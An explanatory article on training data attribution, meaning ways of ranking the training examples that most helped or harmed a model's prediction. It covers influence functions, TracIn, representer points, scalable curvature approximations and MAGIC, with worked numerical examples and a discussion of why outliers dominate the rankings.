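# Explaining a model's prediction by its most helpful and most harmful training examples, and what such explanations can show

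## What does it mean to explain a prediction by training examples?

An explanation by training examples accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by pointing to items in its training data. If an image classifier labels a photograph "fish", the explanation is a short list of the training photographs that most supported that answer and, usually, those that most opposed it. The more familiar heat map instead marks regions of the photograph being classified. Methods that produce such lists are called training data attribution. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), their uses include finding faults in models, selecting data, and working out credit and payment for the data's owners.

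### From training to the leave-one-out effect

A training example is usually an input together with its correct output, such as a photograph with the label "zucchini". The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a score for each possible output. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For classifiers, it is often the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, which is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training goes through the examples many times, and each step shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on the examples used in that step. This direction is computed from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes.

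Each training step also changes the loss on inputs outside the current batch, which lets us connect a prediction to particular training examples. *TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021), which introduces a Google method of the same name, uses a picture of a zucchini strapped in by a seatbelt. Training on other pictures of zucchinis lowers the loss on this one, and training on pictures labeled "seatbelt" raises it. Training on a picture labeled "sunglasses" that also shows a seatbelt lowers the loss too, because it weakens the link between a visible seatbelt and the answer "seatbelt". Someone browsing the data for pictures relevant to zucchinis would probably have passed over that picture.

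When training ends, only the parameters remain, and they carry no record of which example moved them where. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore put the question as a counterfactual: how would the model's predictions change if one training example had not been there? The direct way to answer is to remove the example, train again, and compare the two models on the test example, meaning the input whose prediction needs explaining together with a chosen output. The difference is the leave-one-out effect:

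*influence of a training example = loss at the test example after training without it − loss at the test example after training with it*

Suppose a model trained on all the data gives the correct label of a test example a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.223. If one photograph had been left out of training, the probability would have been 0.75 and the loss 0.288. The photograph's influence is the difference between the two losses, +0.065, which is positive because training on the photograph improved the prediction.

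Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s who wanted to know how much a single outlier could change a fitted line. Refitting the line without each point in turn already took a lot of computation, so they looked for more efficient methods. Measuring the effect of leaving out each of *n* training examples takes *n* + 1 rounds of training, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as typically infeasible for current models. Nearly every list of influential examples is therefore an estimate, most often from influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to approximate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

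Some methods measure how much an example contributed during training, rather than the effect of removing it. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TracIn, defines influence as the total drop in the test loss over all the training steps that used the example. The two definitions can give very different results. If the training data contains two copies of the same photograph, removing one may change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other, yet both copies contributed to the model during training. So "this example influenced the prediction" can mean that the prediction depends on the example, or only that the example contributed to it.

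### Helpful and harmful to what?

Researchers use different names for helpful and harmful training examples. Koh and Liang call a training example helpful if removing it would raise the test loss and harmful if removing it would lower the loss. Pruthi and colleagues call them proponents and opponents, which they chose as neutral terms. Researchers also differ on which sign to give helpful examples. Koh and Liang's formula gives them a negative number because it tracks how the loss changes when an example gains weight. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) keeps that convention, while Pruthi and colleagues give helpful examples a positive number. From here on, a helpful example, or proponent, has positive influence, meaning that it lowers the loss at the test example. A harmful example, or opponent, has negative influence.

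A "harmful" training example, or opponent, is harmful to the prediction on one chosen test example, and it can still be good data. Pruthi and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort Wikipedia articles into 14 categories and looked up the opponents of an article in the category "office holder", about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain in the 1930s. The top three were articles about artists: a Polish poet who was also a politician, an American pop singer who was also a politician, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. All three are reasonably labeled, but they count as opponents because training on them makes the classifier more likely to put an article that mentions politics under "artist".

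In a starker case, Koh and Liang took a training set of hospital records and removed 20 children who had not been readmitted after a hospital stay. Only four children remained, three of them readmitted, and the resulting model made many errors on children. For one child it got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three readmitted children came out as strongly harmful and the fourth as strongly helpful. The three harmful records had nothing wrong with them. The model erred because the other 20 records were missing, which a list of training examples cannot show.

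A training example can be harmful even if it has the same label as the test example. In a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found many 7s that were harmful to the classification of a particular test 7. Given the model's parameters, these 7s were so unlike the test image that training on them lowered the probability the model assigned to "7" for that image.

Which training examples count as helpful or harmful depends on the target, the quantity whose rise or fall the list explains. A loss compares the prediction with a label, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this label may be any possible output, not only the true one. Choosing between the true label and the model's answer hardly matters when the prediction is correct, because the two are the same, but when the prediction is wrong, the choice can swap the helpful and harmful examples.

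Jørgensen and colleagues describe a classifier that read a handwritten 4 as a 2. With the true label, 4, as the target, six of the ten most influential training images were harmful 2s that resembled the misread digit, and three were helpful 4s. The 2s pushed the model towards the answer it gave. A person who asks "why did the model say 2?" and looks at the helpful examples will find pictures of 4s, which worked against that answer. With 2 as the target, the lookalike 2s would probably be helpful instead. In a two-class logistic regression, the helpful and harmful examples swap exactly. Under Koh and Liang's formula, switching the target label flips the sign of every score and multiplies all of them by the same positive factor, so the two groups trade places and keep their order. With ten digits the swap is only approximate, since an image of a 7 may make both 4 and 2 less probable.

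The terms excitatory and inhibitory add to the confusion. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) explain the score of a class instead of a loss, and call training examples excitatory if they raise that score and inhibitory if they lower it. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat these terms as synonyms for proponent and opponent, but Pruthi and colleagues more carefully note that the two pairs match when the prediction is right and reverse when it is wrong.

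Even when the target is well chosen, an explanation covers only that target. Yeh and colleagues examined a classifier that mislabelled 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each showed an antelope but was labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant, so the model had learned to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appeared with something larger. This explains why the score for "antelope" was low but leaves open why "deer" scored highest, since a picture labelled "zebra" gives no obvious reason to answer "deer".

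In recent work on language models, researchers choose targets more deliberately. A target can be any differentiable quantity. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the loss on a single piece of text is often a poor target because it tends to pick out training texts that share wording with the query. For a broad trait such as flattery, they instead use a direction in the model's internal activations that tracks the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues use the difference between two targets. They compute a training sentence's influence on "The boy hurt himself" and subtract its influence on "The boy hurt herself". This largely cancels the sentence's influence on text about boys and injuries in general, so what remains should concern the choice of pronoun.

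### Neighbours, prototypes and counterfactual examples

Influential examples are one of several kinds of example-based explanation. *Comparables XAI* (2026) lists prototypes, nearest neighbours and counterfactual examples as the typical forms. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that show real data instead of generated cases, adds influential examples and semi-factuals. All of these can look alike on a screen, as a row of pictures beside the one whose prediction is being explained, but they mean different things.

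| Kind of example | Rule for choosing it | What showing it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Influential example | Largest effect on the target, by removal or over the course of training | Learning from this example moved the model towards or away from the target |
| Nearest neighbour | Smallest distance to the test input | This case resembles that one |
| Prototype | Typical of a class or of the whole dataset | Members of this class generally look like this |
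| Counterfactual example | Closest case that gets a different answer | A case about this different would get another answer |
| Semi-factual | Farthest case that still gets the same answer | Even a case this different would get the same answer |

Only influential examples are claimed to have shaped the model. A nearest neighbour could be a photograph that the model never trained on and still resemble the test image just as closely. The duplicate photographs show that even a nearest neighbour in the training data may have little influence. An exact copy of the test image is its nearest neighbour by any measure, but the copy's leave-one-out effect may be close to zero if the training data holds a second copy.

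Neighbours can still provide information about the model if one measures distance between activations in the network's last hidden layer, because this distance reflects what the model has learned to treat as similar. Several of the methods that Poché and colleagues review work this way. Distance between raw pixels depends only on the data. Prototypes are often chosen without using the model, in which case they summarise the dataset and don't explain any particular prediction.

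The word "counterfactual" has two uses here. In the leave-one-out question, it refers to a change in the training data, which changes the model while the input stays fixed. A counterfactual example instead changes the input and keeps the same model. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) defines such an example as the nearest training example whose label differs from the model's prediction. This guarantees a realistic case, but it may be far from the input because real data is often too sparse to contain a close match with a different label.

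### Dogs, fish and a chameleon

Influential training examples sometimes resemble the test example, and whether they do can reveal something about the model. Koh and Liang showed this with two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish, using 900 ImageNet images of each. One was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function kernel, an older kind of model that here compared images by the distance between their raw pixels. The other was Inception v3, a deep network that was then state of the art. Koh and Liang kept the network's existing parameters fixed and trained only its top layer on the new task. They then computed the influence of each of the 1,800 training images on a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly.

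For the SVM, a training image's influence fell with its pixel distance from the test image, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful. The model behaved like a soft version of nearest-neighbour lookup, and its two most helpful images resembled the test fish only superficially. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. The two most helpful images were of clownfish, and Koh and Liang concluded that the network had learned the distinctive features of that species. Both fish and dogs could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful images were dogs.

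A training image of a dog can help a two-class model recognize a fish, because learning that one image is a dog also makes the model more likely to classify images with opposite features as fish. The helpful dogs looked very different from the test fish in terms of the network's features. The harmful 7s were the opposite case, with the right label but the wrong features.

The comparison is good evidence that two models can reach the same correct answer in different ways, which their predictions alone would not have shown. It is weaker evidence of what Inception had learned. The SVM result was expected, since its kernel is based on distance. The claim about clownfish features depends on human interpretation of two pictures for one test image, because the scores rank whole images and do not identify a stripe or a fin. Only the top layer was trained on the 1,800 images, so the ranking also leaves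 out the earlier data that shaped the features that layer used.

Pruthi and colleagues, who developed TracIn, give a similar example from a much larger training set, 1.28 million ImageNet images in 1,000 classes. For a test image of a chameleon, the proponents were mostly other chameleons. The opponents included an agama, which is a related lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. Liu and Pruthi took this as a sign of the chameleon's ability to blend in, and they compared the result with the image's nearest neighbours in the network's next-to-last layer. A list of neighbours has no real equivalent of an opponent, because the images at its far end are merely dissimilar, whereas opponents are similar images from other classes, the ones most likely to cause confusion. The camouflage interpretation is plausible, though it too comes from people looking at the pictures. Pruthi and colleagues had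 also removed the training images that the model itself misclassified before displaying the list, because such images turn up as strong proponents or opponents for many unrelated test examples.

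## How are the most helpful and most harmful examples computed?

A program finds the most helpful and most harmful examples by scoring every training example against the chosen test example, sorting the scores, and displaying the examples at the top and bottom. The score is often the influence function's estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Most methods researchers now use on large models simplify the influence function's formula or reduce the computation it requires.

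### Deriving the influence function

The derivation replaces deletion with a small change in weight. Koh and Liang start from parameters θ that minimise the average loss over *n* training examples, then add a little extra weight ε to the loss on example *i*:

*θ(ε) = the parameters that minimise (average training loss) + ε × (loss on example i)*

With ε = 0, this is the original model. Each example already has weight 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε = −1/*n* removes example *i*.

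The next step is to find how far the minimum moves. At the original minimum, the gradient of the average training loss is zero. The extra weight adds ε*g*ᵢ to it, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example *i*, so the parameters have to shift by some amount Δ that brings the total back to zero. Close to the minimum, a shift of Δ changes the gradient by about *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Therefore:

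*HΔ + εgᵢ ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gᵢ*

This is a single step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss surface as a bowl with the curvature at the current point and moves to the bottom. Setting ε = −1/*n* removes example *i*, and the predicted shift in the parameters is then *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ/*n*.

The chain rule then carries this shift over to the test example. If *g*_test is the gradient of the test loss, a small shift Δ changes the test loss by about *g*_testᵀΔ, the sum of the products of their matching entries. So:

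*influence of example i ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ*

A training example with a positive value is a proponent. Many implementations drop the factor 1/*n* because it is the same for every example and so does not affect their order.

The derivation makes two simplifications. First, it extrapolates linearly from a tiny change in an example's weight to the example's complete removal. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that this makes the estimate symmetric: adding a second copy of an example should change the loss by as much as removing the original, in the opposite direction. Second, it treats the curvature, *H*, as unchanged by the removal, although the example contributes to it. Koh and Liang's proof also assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, or shaped like a single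 bowl. Neural networks rarely satisfy either condition.

### What each factor does

The training gradient *g*ᵢ measures how strongly an example pulls on the parameters. If the model already fits an example well, the gradient is close to zero, so removing the example should change little. In logistic regression, the gradient's size is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Other things equal, the gradient is fifty times as large for an example whose correct label gets 50% probability as for one whose correct label gets 99%.

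The test gradient *g*_test shows which parameter changes affect this prediction. A training example with a huge gradient has no influence if it changes only parameters that the prediction doesn't depend on.

The inverse Hessian *H*⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of the other examples' "resistance" to a removal. One example can move the parameters a long way in directions of low curvature, where a change would raise the loss on few other examples, but it moves them little in directions of high curvature, where a change would raise the loss on many.

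Dividing by the curvature can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0) and training example B has gradient (0, 1). A plain dot product gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature first gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 10, because the rest of the data barely constrains the second parameter.

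Koh and Liang tested the score without each factor on their classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the factor for training loss, the score overstated the influence of many images that the model already fitted. Without the curvature factor, *H*⁻¹, every training 7 came out as helpful to a test 7 and every 1 as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative and the label alone decides the sign. With *H*⁻¹ included, some training 7s come out as harmful.

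### Four points and a line

We can work through a one-parameter example by hand by fitting the line *y* = θ*x* to four training examples, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 0), with the loss ½(θ*x* − *y*)². The first three lie on the line *y* = *x* and the fourth is an outlier. The best slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², or 14/30 ≈ 0.467. The second derivative of the loss on one example is *x*², so the Hessian is the average of *x*², or 30/4 = 7.5.

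Suppose the test example is (2, 2). The model predicts 0.933, so the loss is 0.569. The gradient at an example is (θ*x* − *y*)*x*, which is −2.133 for the test example. For the training example (3, 3), the gradient is −4.8, and the influence is ¼ × (−2.133) × (−4.8) / 7.5 = 0.341. The table compares the estimates with the result of removing each point and refitting the line.

| Training example removed | Its gradient | Predicted change in test loss | Real change in test loss |
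|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.533 | +0.038 | +0.040 |
| (2, 2) | −2.133 | +0.152 | +0.189 |
| (3, 3) | −4.800 | +0.341 | +0.592 |
| (4, 0) | +7.467 | −0.531 | −0.569 |

The signs and the order from most helpful to most harmful are all correct. But the top proponent of the test example (2, 2) is (3, 3), even though the training data contains an exact copy of (2, 2). The copy has less than half the influence of (3, 3). The line's error is larger at *x* = 3, and the same change in slope moves the prediction further there, so (3, 3) has a larger effect on the slope.

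The outlier is the top opponent because it lowers the slope from 1 to 0.467. Without it, the line passes through the other three points and the test loss falls to zero.

The estimate wrongly ranks the outlier as the most important example, when (3, 3) matters slightly more. The predicted effect sizes are 0.531 for the outlier and 0.341 for (3, 3), while the actual sizes are 0.569 and 0.592.

Both simplifications contribute to this. The formula divides by the curvature of all four points, which sums to 30, but only 21 is left without (3, 3). It therefore predicts that the slope falls by 0.160, when it really falls by 0.229. The formula also treats the test loss as a straight line, although the loss rises faster and faster as the prediction moves away from the target. For (3, 3), both errors make the estimate too low. For (4, 0), the predicted change in slope is less than half the real one,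 but the straight line exaggerates how much a given change reduces the loss. These errors partly offset each other, so the estimate for this outlier is close mostly by luck.

Adding a second copy of (3, 3) lowers the test loss by 0.232, while removing the only copy raises it by 0.592. The formula also wrongly predicts that these two changes are the same size, 0.341.

These errors are large because one point is a quarter of the data. In a large dataset, a single example usually contributes a tiny share of the curvature. Koh and Liang found that predicted and real changes matched closely for logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. This result does not show whether they also match in neural networks.

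### TracIn

TracIn scores a training example by summing the drops in test loss over the training steps that used it. It requires neither a Hessian nor a model trained to a minimum. Pruthi and colleagues estimate each drop from gradients. With ordinary gradient descent, training on example *i* shifts the parameters by −η*g*ᵢ, where η is the learning rate. The test loss then falls by about η times the dot product of the gradients *g*_test and *g*ᵢ. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on example *i* also lowers the test loss.

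An exact calculation would have to revisit every step. In practice, developers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and the usable form of TracIn evaluates the gradients only there:

*TracIn score of example i = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate) × (g_test · gᵢ)*

When a step uses a batch of examples, each one gets the credit for its own part of the batch's gradient.

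Under TracIn's exact definition, with one example per training step, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total drop in the test loss over training. Influence-function scores are computed on the finished model. If that model is at a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients cancel, so the scores sum to zero, as they do for the four predictions in the table.

The four points show how this can change a ranking. The slope starts at zero, and we take three steps of gradient descent on all four points at once, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope goes to 0.35, then 0.438, then 0.459, which is almost the best value. The credit for the loss at (2, 2) is as follows.

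| Training example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.174 |
| (2, 2) | 0.400 | 0.169 | 0.127 | 0.696 |
| (3, 3) | 0.900 | 0.380 | 0.285 | 1.565 |
| (4, 0) | 0.000 | −0.364 | −0.394 | −0.758 |

The outlier has no effect in the first step, since a slope of zero already predicts its value correctly. It becomes an opponent only once the other points have pulled the slope up. By total size, (3, 3) now counts about twice as much as the outlier, the reverse of the influence function's order. (The totals add up to 1.68 and the real drop is 1.42, because steps this large strain the straight-line approximation.)

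If training continued, the slope would barely change, but the points would keep pushing it in opposite directions and their totals would keep growing. By the ninth step, the outlier's total would be the larger one. TracIn scores therefore depend on how long training lasted and which checkpoints the sum includes.

Pruthi and colleagues saw similar effects in real networks. They planted wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used the scores from different checkpoints to find them. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more of the mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. In a small digit classifier, scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed more closely with the step-by-step calculation than scores from the last checkpoint, when the loss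 had flattened and the gradients were small. The straight-line approximation worked well, with a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and real changes in loss per step.

Many researchers nevertheless use only the final checkpoint because it takes less compute. Sindlinger and colleagues call their version gradient similarity. It amounts to the influence function with *H* replaced by the identity matrix, which treats every direction as equally curved. In the two-parameter case above, it would rank A above B. It also loses TracIn's main advantage, because an example that the model learned early and now fits perfectly has almost no gradient at the final checkpoint.

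### Representer points

In the representer method, Yeh and colleagues take the score of a class, before the model converts it into a probability, and split it exactly into one term per training example. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a matrix of weights by a list of features that the earlier layers have computed from the input. Suppose training has settled at a point where the gradient is zero, and that it included a penalty of λ times the squared size of the last-layer weights. At such a point, the pull of the training examples on those weights must balance the pull of the penalty towards zero. The weights are then a sum of the training examples' features, each multiplied by a number αᵢ, and the class score of a test example becomes:

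*class score = sum over training examples of αᵢ × (features of example i · features of the test example)*

The number αᵢ equals −1/(2λ*n*) times the rate at which the loss on example *i* changes with that example's own class score. It is large when the model fits the example badly, so an example ranks high if it is badly fit and resembles the test example in the network's features.

The line through four points works as a last layer with one feature, *x*. Adding a penalty of 0.625θ² makes the best slope 0.4, so the prediction at *x* = 2 is 0.8. The terms for the four training examples are 0.24, 0.96, 2.16 and −2.56, which sum to 0.8. The most excitatory example is (3, 3), and the most inhibitory is the outlier. These terms depend on the test input, *x* = 2, but not on the correct value of *y* there. At *x* = 4 they would all double, so (3, 3) would still be excitatory. But (3, 3) is an opponent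 of the test example (4, 0), because the prediction there is already too high.

The split works only for the last layer because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. The earlier layers pass through nonlinear functions, so no such sum exists for their weights. The method therefore treats the features as fixed and ignores how training examples shaped them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, names this as the method's main drawback compared with influence functions, which can use the whole network.

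In an ordinary classifier trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, αᵢ for a given class is positive for training examples with that class's label and negative for all others. Many networks also produce features that are never negative, so the sign of an example's contribution depends only on αᵢ. In such a network, only pictures labelled "fish" can be excitatory for "fish", so the representer method could not have identified the dog pictures that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish.

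Most existing models were not trained with the right penalty or to a point where the gradient is exactly zero, so Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer to reproduce the original model's outputs. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. The explanation then describes the new layer, which may have different weights from the original even though its outputs are nearly the same.

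### Working around the Hessian

The influence function is harder to scale than either alternative. A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with *p*² entries, so a network with one million parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Inverting it takes on the order of *p*³ operations.

Koh and Liang used a known method to multiply the Hessian by any vector without writing the matrix down. Each multiplication takes about as long as one gradient calculation. From these Hessian-vector products, they found *H*⁻¹*g*_test and then took its dot product with each training gradient. The slow step, finding *H*⁻¹*g*_test, therefore happens once per prediction instead of once per training example.

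Two common methods use products with *H* to compute a product with *H*⁻¹. The conjugate gradient method turns the task into a minimisation problem and solves it in rounds, each of which goes through all the training data. LiSSA, which is faster, samples one example or a small batch for each update. The update subtracts *H* times the current estimate from that estimate, then adds the original vector. With *H* = 0.5 and an original vector of 1, the estimates go 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. For their digit classifier, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 updates each, which used fewer samples in total than the 55,000 training images. A single run gave noisier scores but still found the most influential images.

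This calculation has to be modified for neural networks because training usually stops short of a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions and be almost flat in others. The calculation divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature, so a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply the gradient by 10,000. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. A constant of 0.01 would reduce that multiplier to about 99. Grosse and colleagues also replace *H* with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature. With these changes, the score is closer to the effect of adjusting the finished model for the example while a penalty keeps its parameters and outputs near their current values. It no longer estimates the effect of training again from scratch without the example.

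### Curvature for large language models

LiSSA often takes thousands of updates, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, so it is too slow for a large language model. Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion by assuming the curvature matrix has a structure that makes it easy to invert.

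They started from Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own block of curvature. The gradient of a layer's weights is built from two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these vary independently, so it can describe the whole block with two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature block of a trillion entries. The two small matrices have a million entries each, and inverting them separately is enough to invert the block.

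The independence assumption is crude. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that the two small matrices define but re-estimates the curvature along each direction from the data. It is fitted once per model and can be reused for every query. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed, so their scores omit any influence through the attention layers.

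The correction in EK-FAC added little when Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models and looked for the training sentences behind four grammatical patterns. With K-FAC, 55.9% of the top-ten sentences contained the pattern, and with EK-FAC 56.1%, a gain they judged too small to justify another pass over the data. The way of applying K-FAC made a larger difference. In a trial with 16 pairs of queries per pattern, scores from compressed gradients correlated only at 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from the query-batching scheme that Grosse and colleagues use. So naming K-FAC does not fully specify how a list was produced.

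### Too many training gradients

Once the curvature could be computed efficiently, the training gradients became the bottleneck. The formula requires a gradient for every candidate example, and computing one for every text in a language model's training data costs as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars in 2023. A naive implementation would incur that cost again for each new query.

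They tried two ways around this. The simpler one used keyword matching to pick 10,000 candidate texts per query and scored only those. This misses texts that influence an answer without sharing its words, which may be the most interesting ones. The other, query batching, handles many queries in one pass over the data. Hundreds of full gradients would not fit in memory, so they stored a compressed version of each query's gradient, with negligible error in the scores. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data and probably missed some texts more influential than the ones they found.

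In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed the training gradients instead. Their method, TrackStar, multiplies the gradient of each training text by a random matrix to reduce it to 65,536 numbers. This random projection roughly preserves dot products, which are all that is needed to compute the score, and the compressed gradients can be reused for any future query. For a model with 8 billion parameters and its complete training set of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), the compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

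TrackStar makes three adjustments to the gradients. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training algorithm has already recorded. After the projection, it applies an approximate curvature matrix estimated partly from the training texts and partly from the queries, so that features common to all the queries, such as the wording of a question template, count for less. It then scales every gradient to the same length, so that texts don't rank highly just because their gradients are unusually large. The resulting score is useful for ranking but no longer estimates how much the test loss would change.

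Chang and colleagues tested which corrections mattered by giving the model one extra training step on each of the ten top-ranked sentences for a factual question and measuring the gain in the probability of the right answer. The candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. Ranking by plain dot products gave an average gain of 0.35%. Scaling the vectors to equal length raised the gain to 0.65%, adding a curvature matrix raised it to 0.85%, and the complete method raised it to 0.90%. Correcting for length and correcting for curvature both help here, but the test measures what a sentence would do if the model trained on it now, which can differ from what it did during the original training.

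The same experiments show that success on a small test may not carry over to a much larger search. TRAK, an earlier method that also uses compressed gradients, had been reasonably good at finding sentences that state a given fact when it searched about 300 candidates per question. When Chang and colleagues ran it on all 19.6 million, it almost never ranked such a sentence near the top. They attribute this mostly to the gradients TRAK uses and its lack of a length correction.

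*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach that needs no training gradients. Berdoz and colleagues take a text that the model has written and make two copies of the model, one adjusted slightly to make that text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then measure how much the loss on each training text differs between the copies. The influence formula helps explain why this can work. Swapping the training and test examples leaves *g*_testᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ unchanged, so for small adjustments the effect of the output on a training text mirrors the effect of that text on the output. Measuring a loss takes less compute than computing a gradient, but every new query requires another pass over the data. They rank training texts by the absolute size of the difference, so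 their lists mix proponents and opponents.

### MAGIC and the exact influence function

The methods for large models described so far all approximate the curvature at the end of training. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead differentiates through the whole training run. It gives each training example an adjustable weight, as in the original derivation, and treats the final test loss as a function of these weights. The slope of that function is the influence function, and it exists even if training has not reached a minimum.

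MAGIC computes the slope by working backwards through training. It starts from the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters, loads the state of the model before the last step, and calculates how each example in that step's batch affected the test loss. It then carries the gradient back through the step and repeats this until it reaches the start of training. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others as needed.

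Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, also differs from other methods in what it predicts. Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Other methods can at best predict how retrained models would behave on average. MAGIC fixes all the random choices and predicts how one specific model would have behaved if trained on different data.

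They tested it by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the real test loss with the predicted loss, and they repeated this for many random subsets. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and real losses was 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Because a nearly exact calculation of the same quantity works so well, these results suggest that poor approximation explains much of the earlier methods' failure in this setting.

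MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example. One query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, but their total compute stays roughly constant as queries are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Explaining 1,000 predictions with MAGIC would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, so Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

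MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. One shortcut is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

Even an exact slope gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing examples. The real effect is not linear, so MAGIC's estimates became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. The four-point example is an extreme case of the same problem. The formula ranked the outlier above (3, 3) even though the gradients and Hessian were exact.

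## Why do the same odd examples top so many lists?

In the four-point example, the influence function ranks the outlier first for the test example (2, 2) because the outlier has the largest gradient. The outlier would also rank first for almost any other test example. The model has only one parameter, so changing the test example multiplies all four scores by the same number, which doesn't change their order by size.

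*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) illustrates the problem with a classifier that separates two groups of points in a plane with a straight line. One outlier is the most influential training example for every test point in a region of the plane, and one of five other badly fitted examples is the most influential everywhere else. The explanation of any prediction the classifier could make would therefore start with one of the same six examples. Models with many parameters produce more varied lists, but they have the same problem in a milder form.

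### Large errors make large gradients

In the influence formula, only the test gradient changes from one prediction to the next, so a training example with a large gradient tends to get a large positive or negative score in many lists.

A large gradient usually comes from a large error, which is why outliers can dominate the parameters of a logistic regression, as Koh and Liang note. Mislabelled examples are an extreme case. If a model gives "dog" a probability close to 1 and the photograph is labelled "fish", the error is almost as large as it can be.

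In logistic regression, the error is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. In least squares, the gradient keeps growing with the distance between the prediction and the target, and Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an outlier's potential influence as unbounded. Moving the fourth point from (4, 0) to (4, −100) would lower the best slope from 0.467 to −12.87. Statisticians have responded with loss functions that cap the influence of any one point.

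Curvature can also move odd examples up the lists. According to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), the gradient of an unrepresentative example may point in a direction of almost no curvature, where removing an example moves the parameters furthest. A typical example resembles many others, so its gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature.

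In text, length is another source of large gradients. When Chang and colleagues searched the training data of their 8-billion-parameter model without correcting for gradient size, they often retrieved long passages unrelated to the question.

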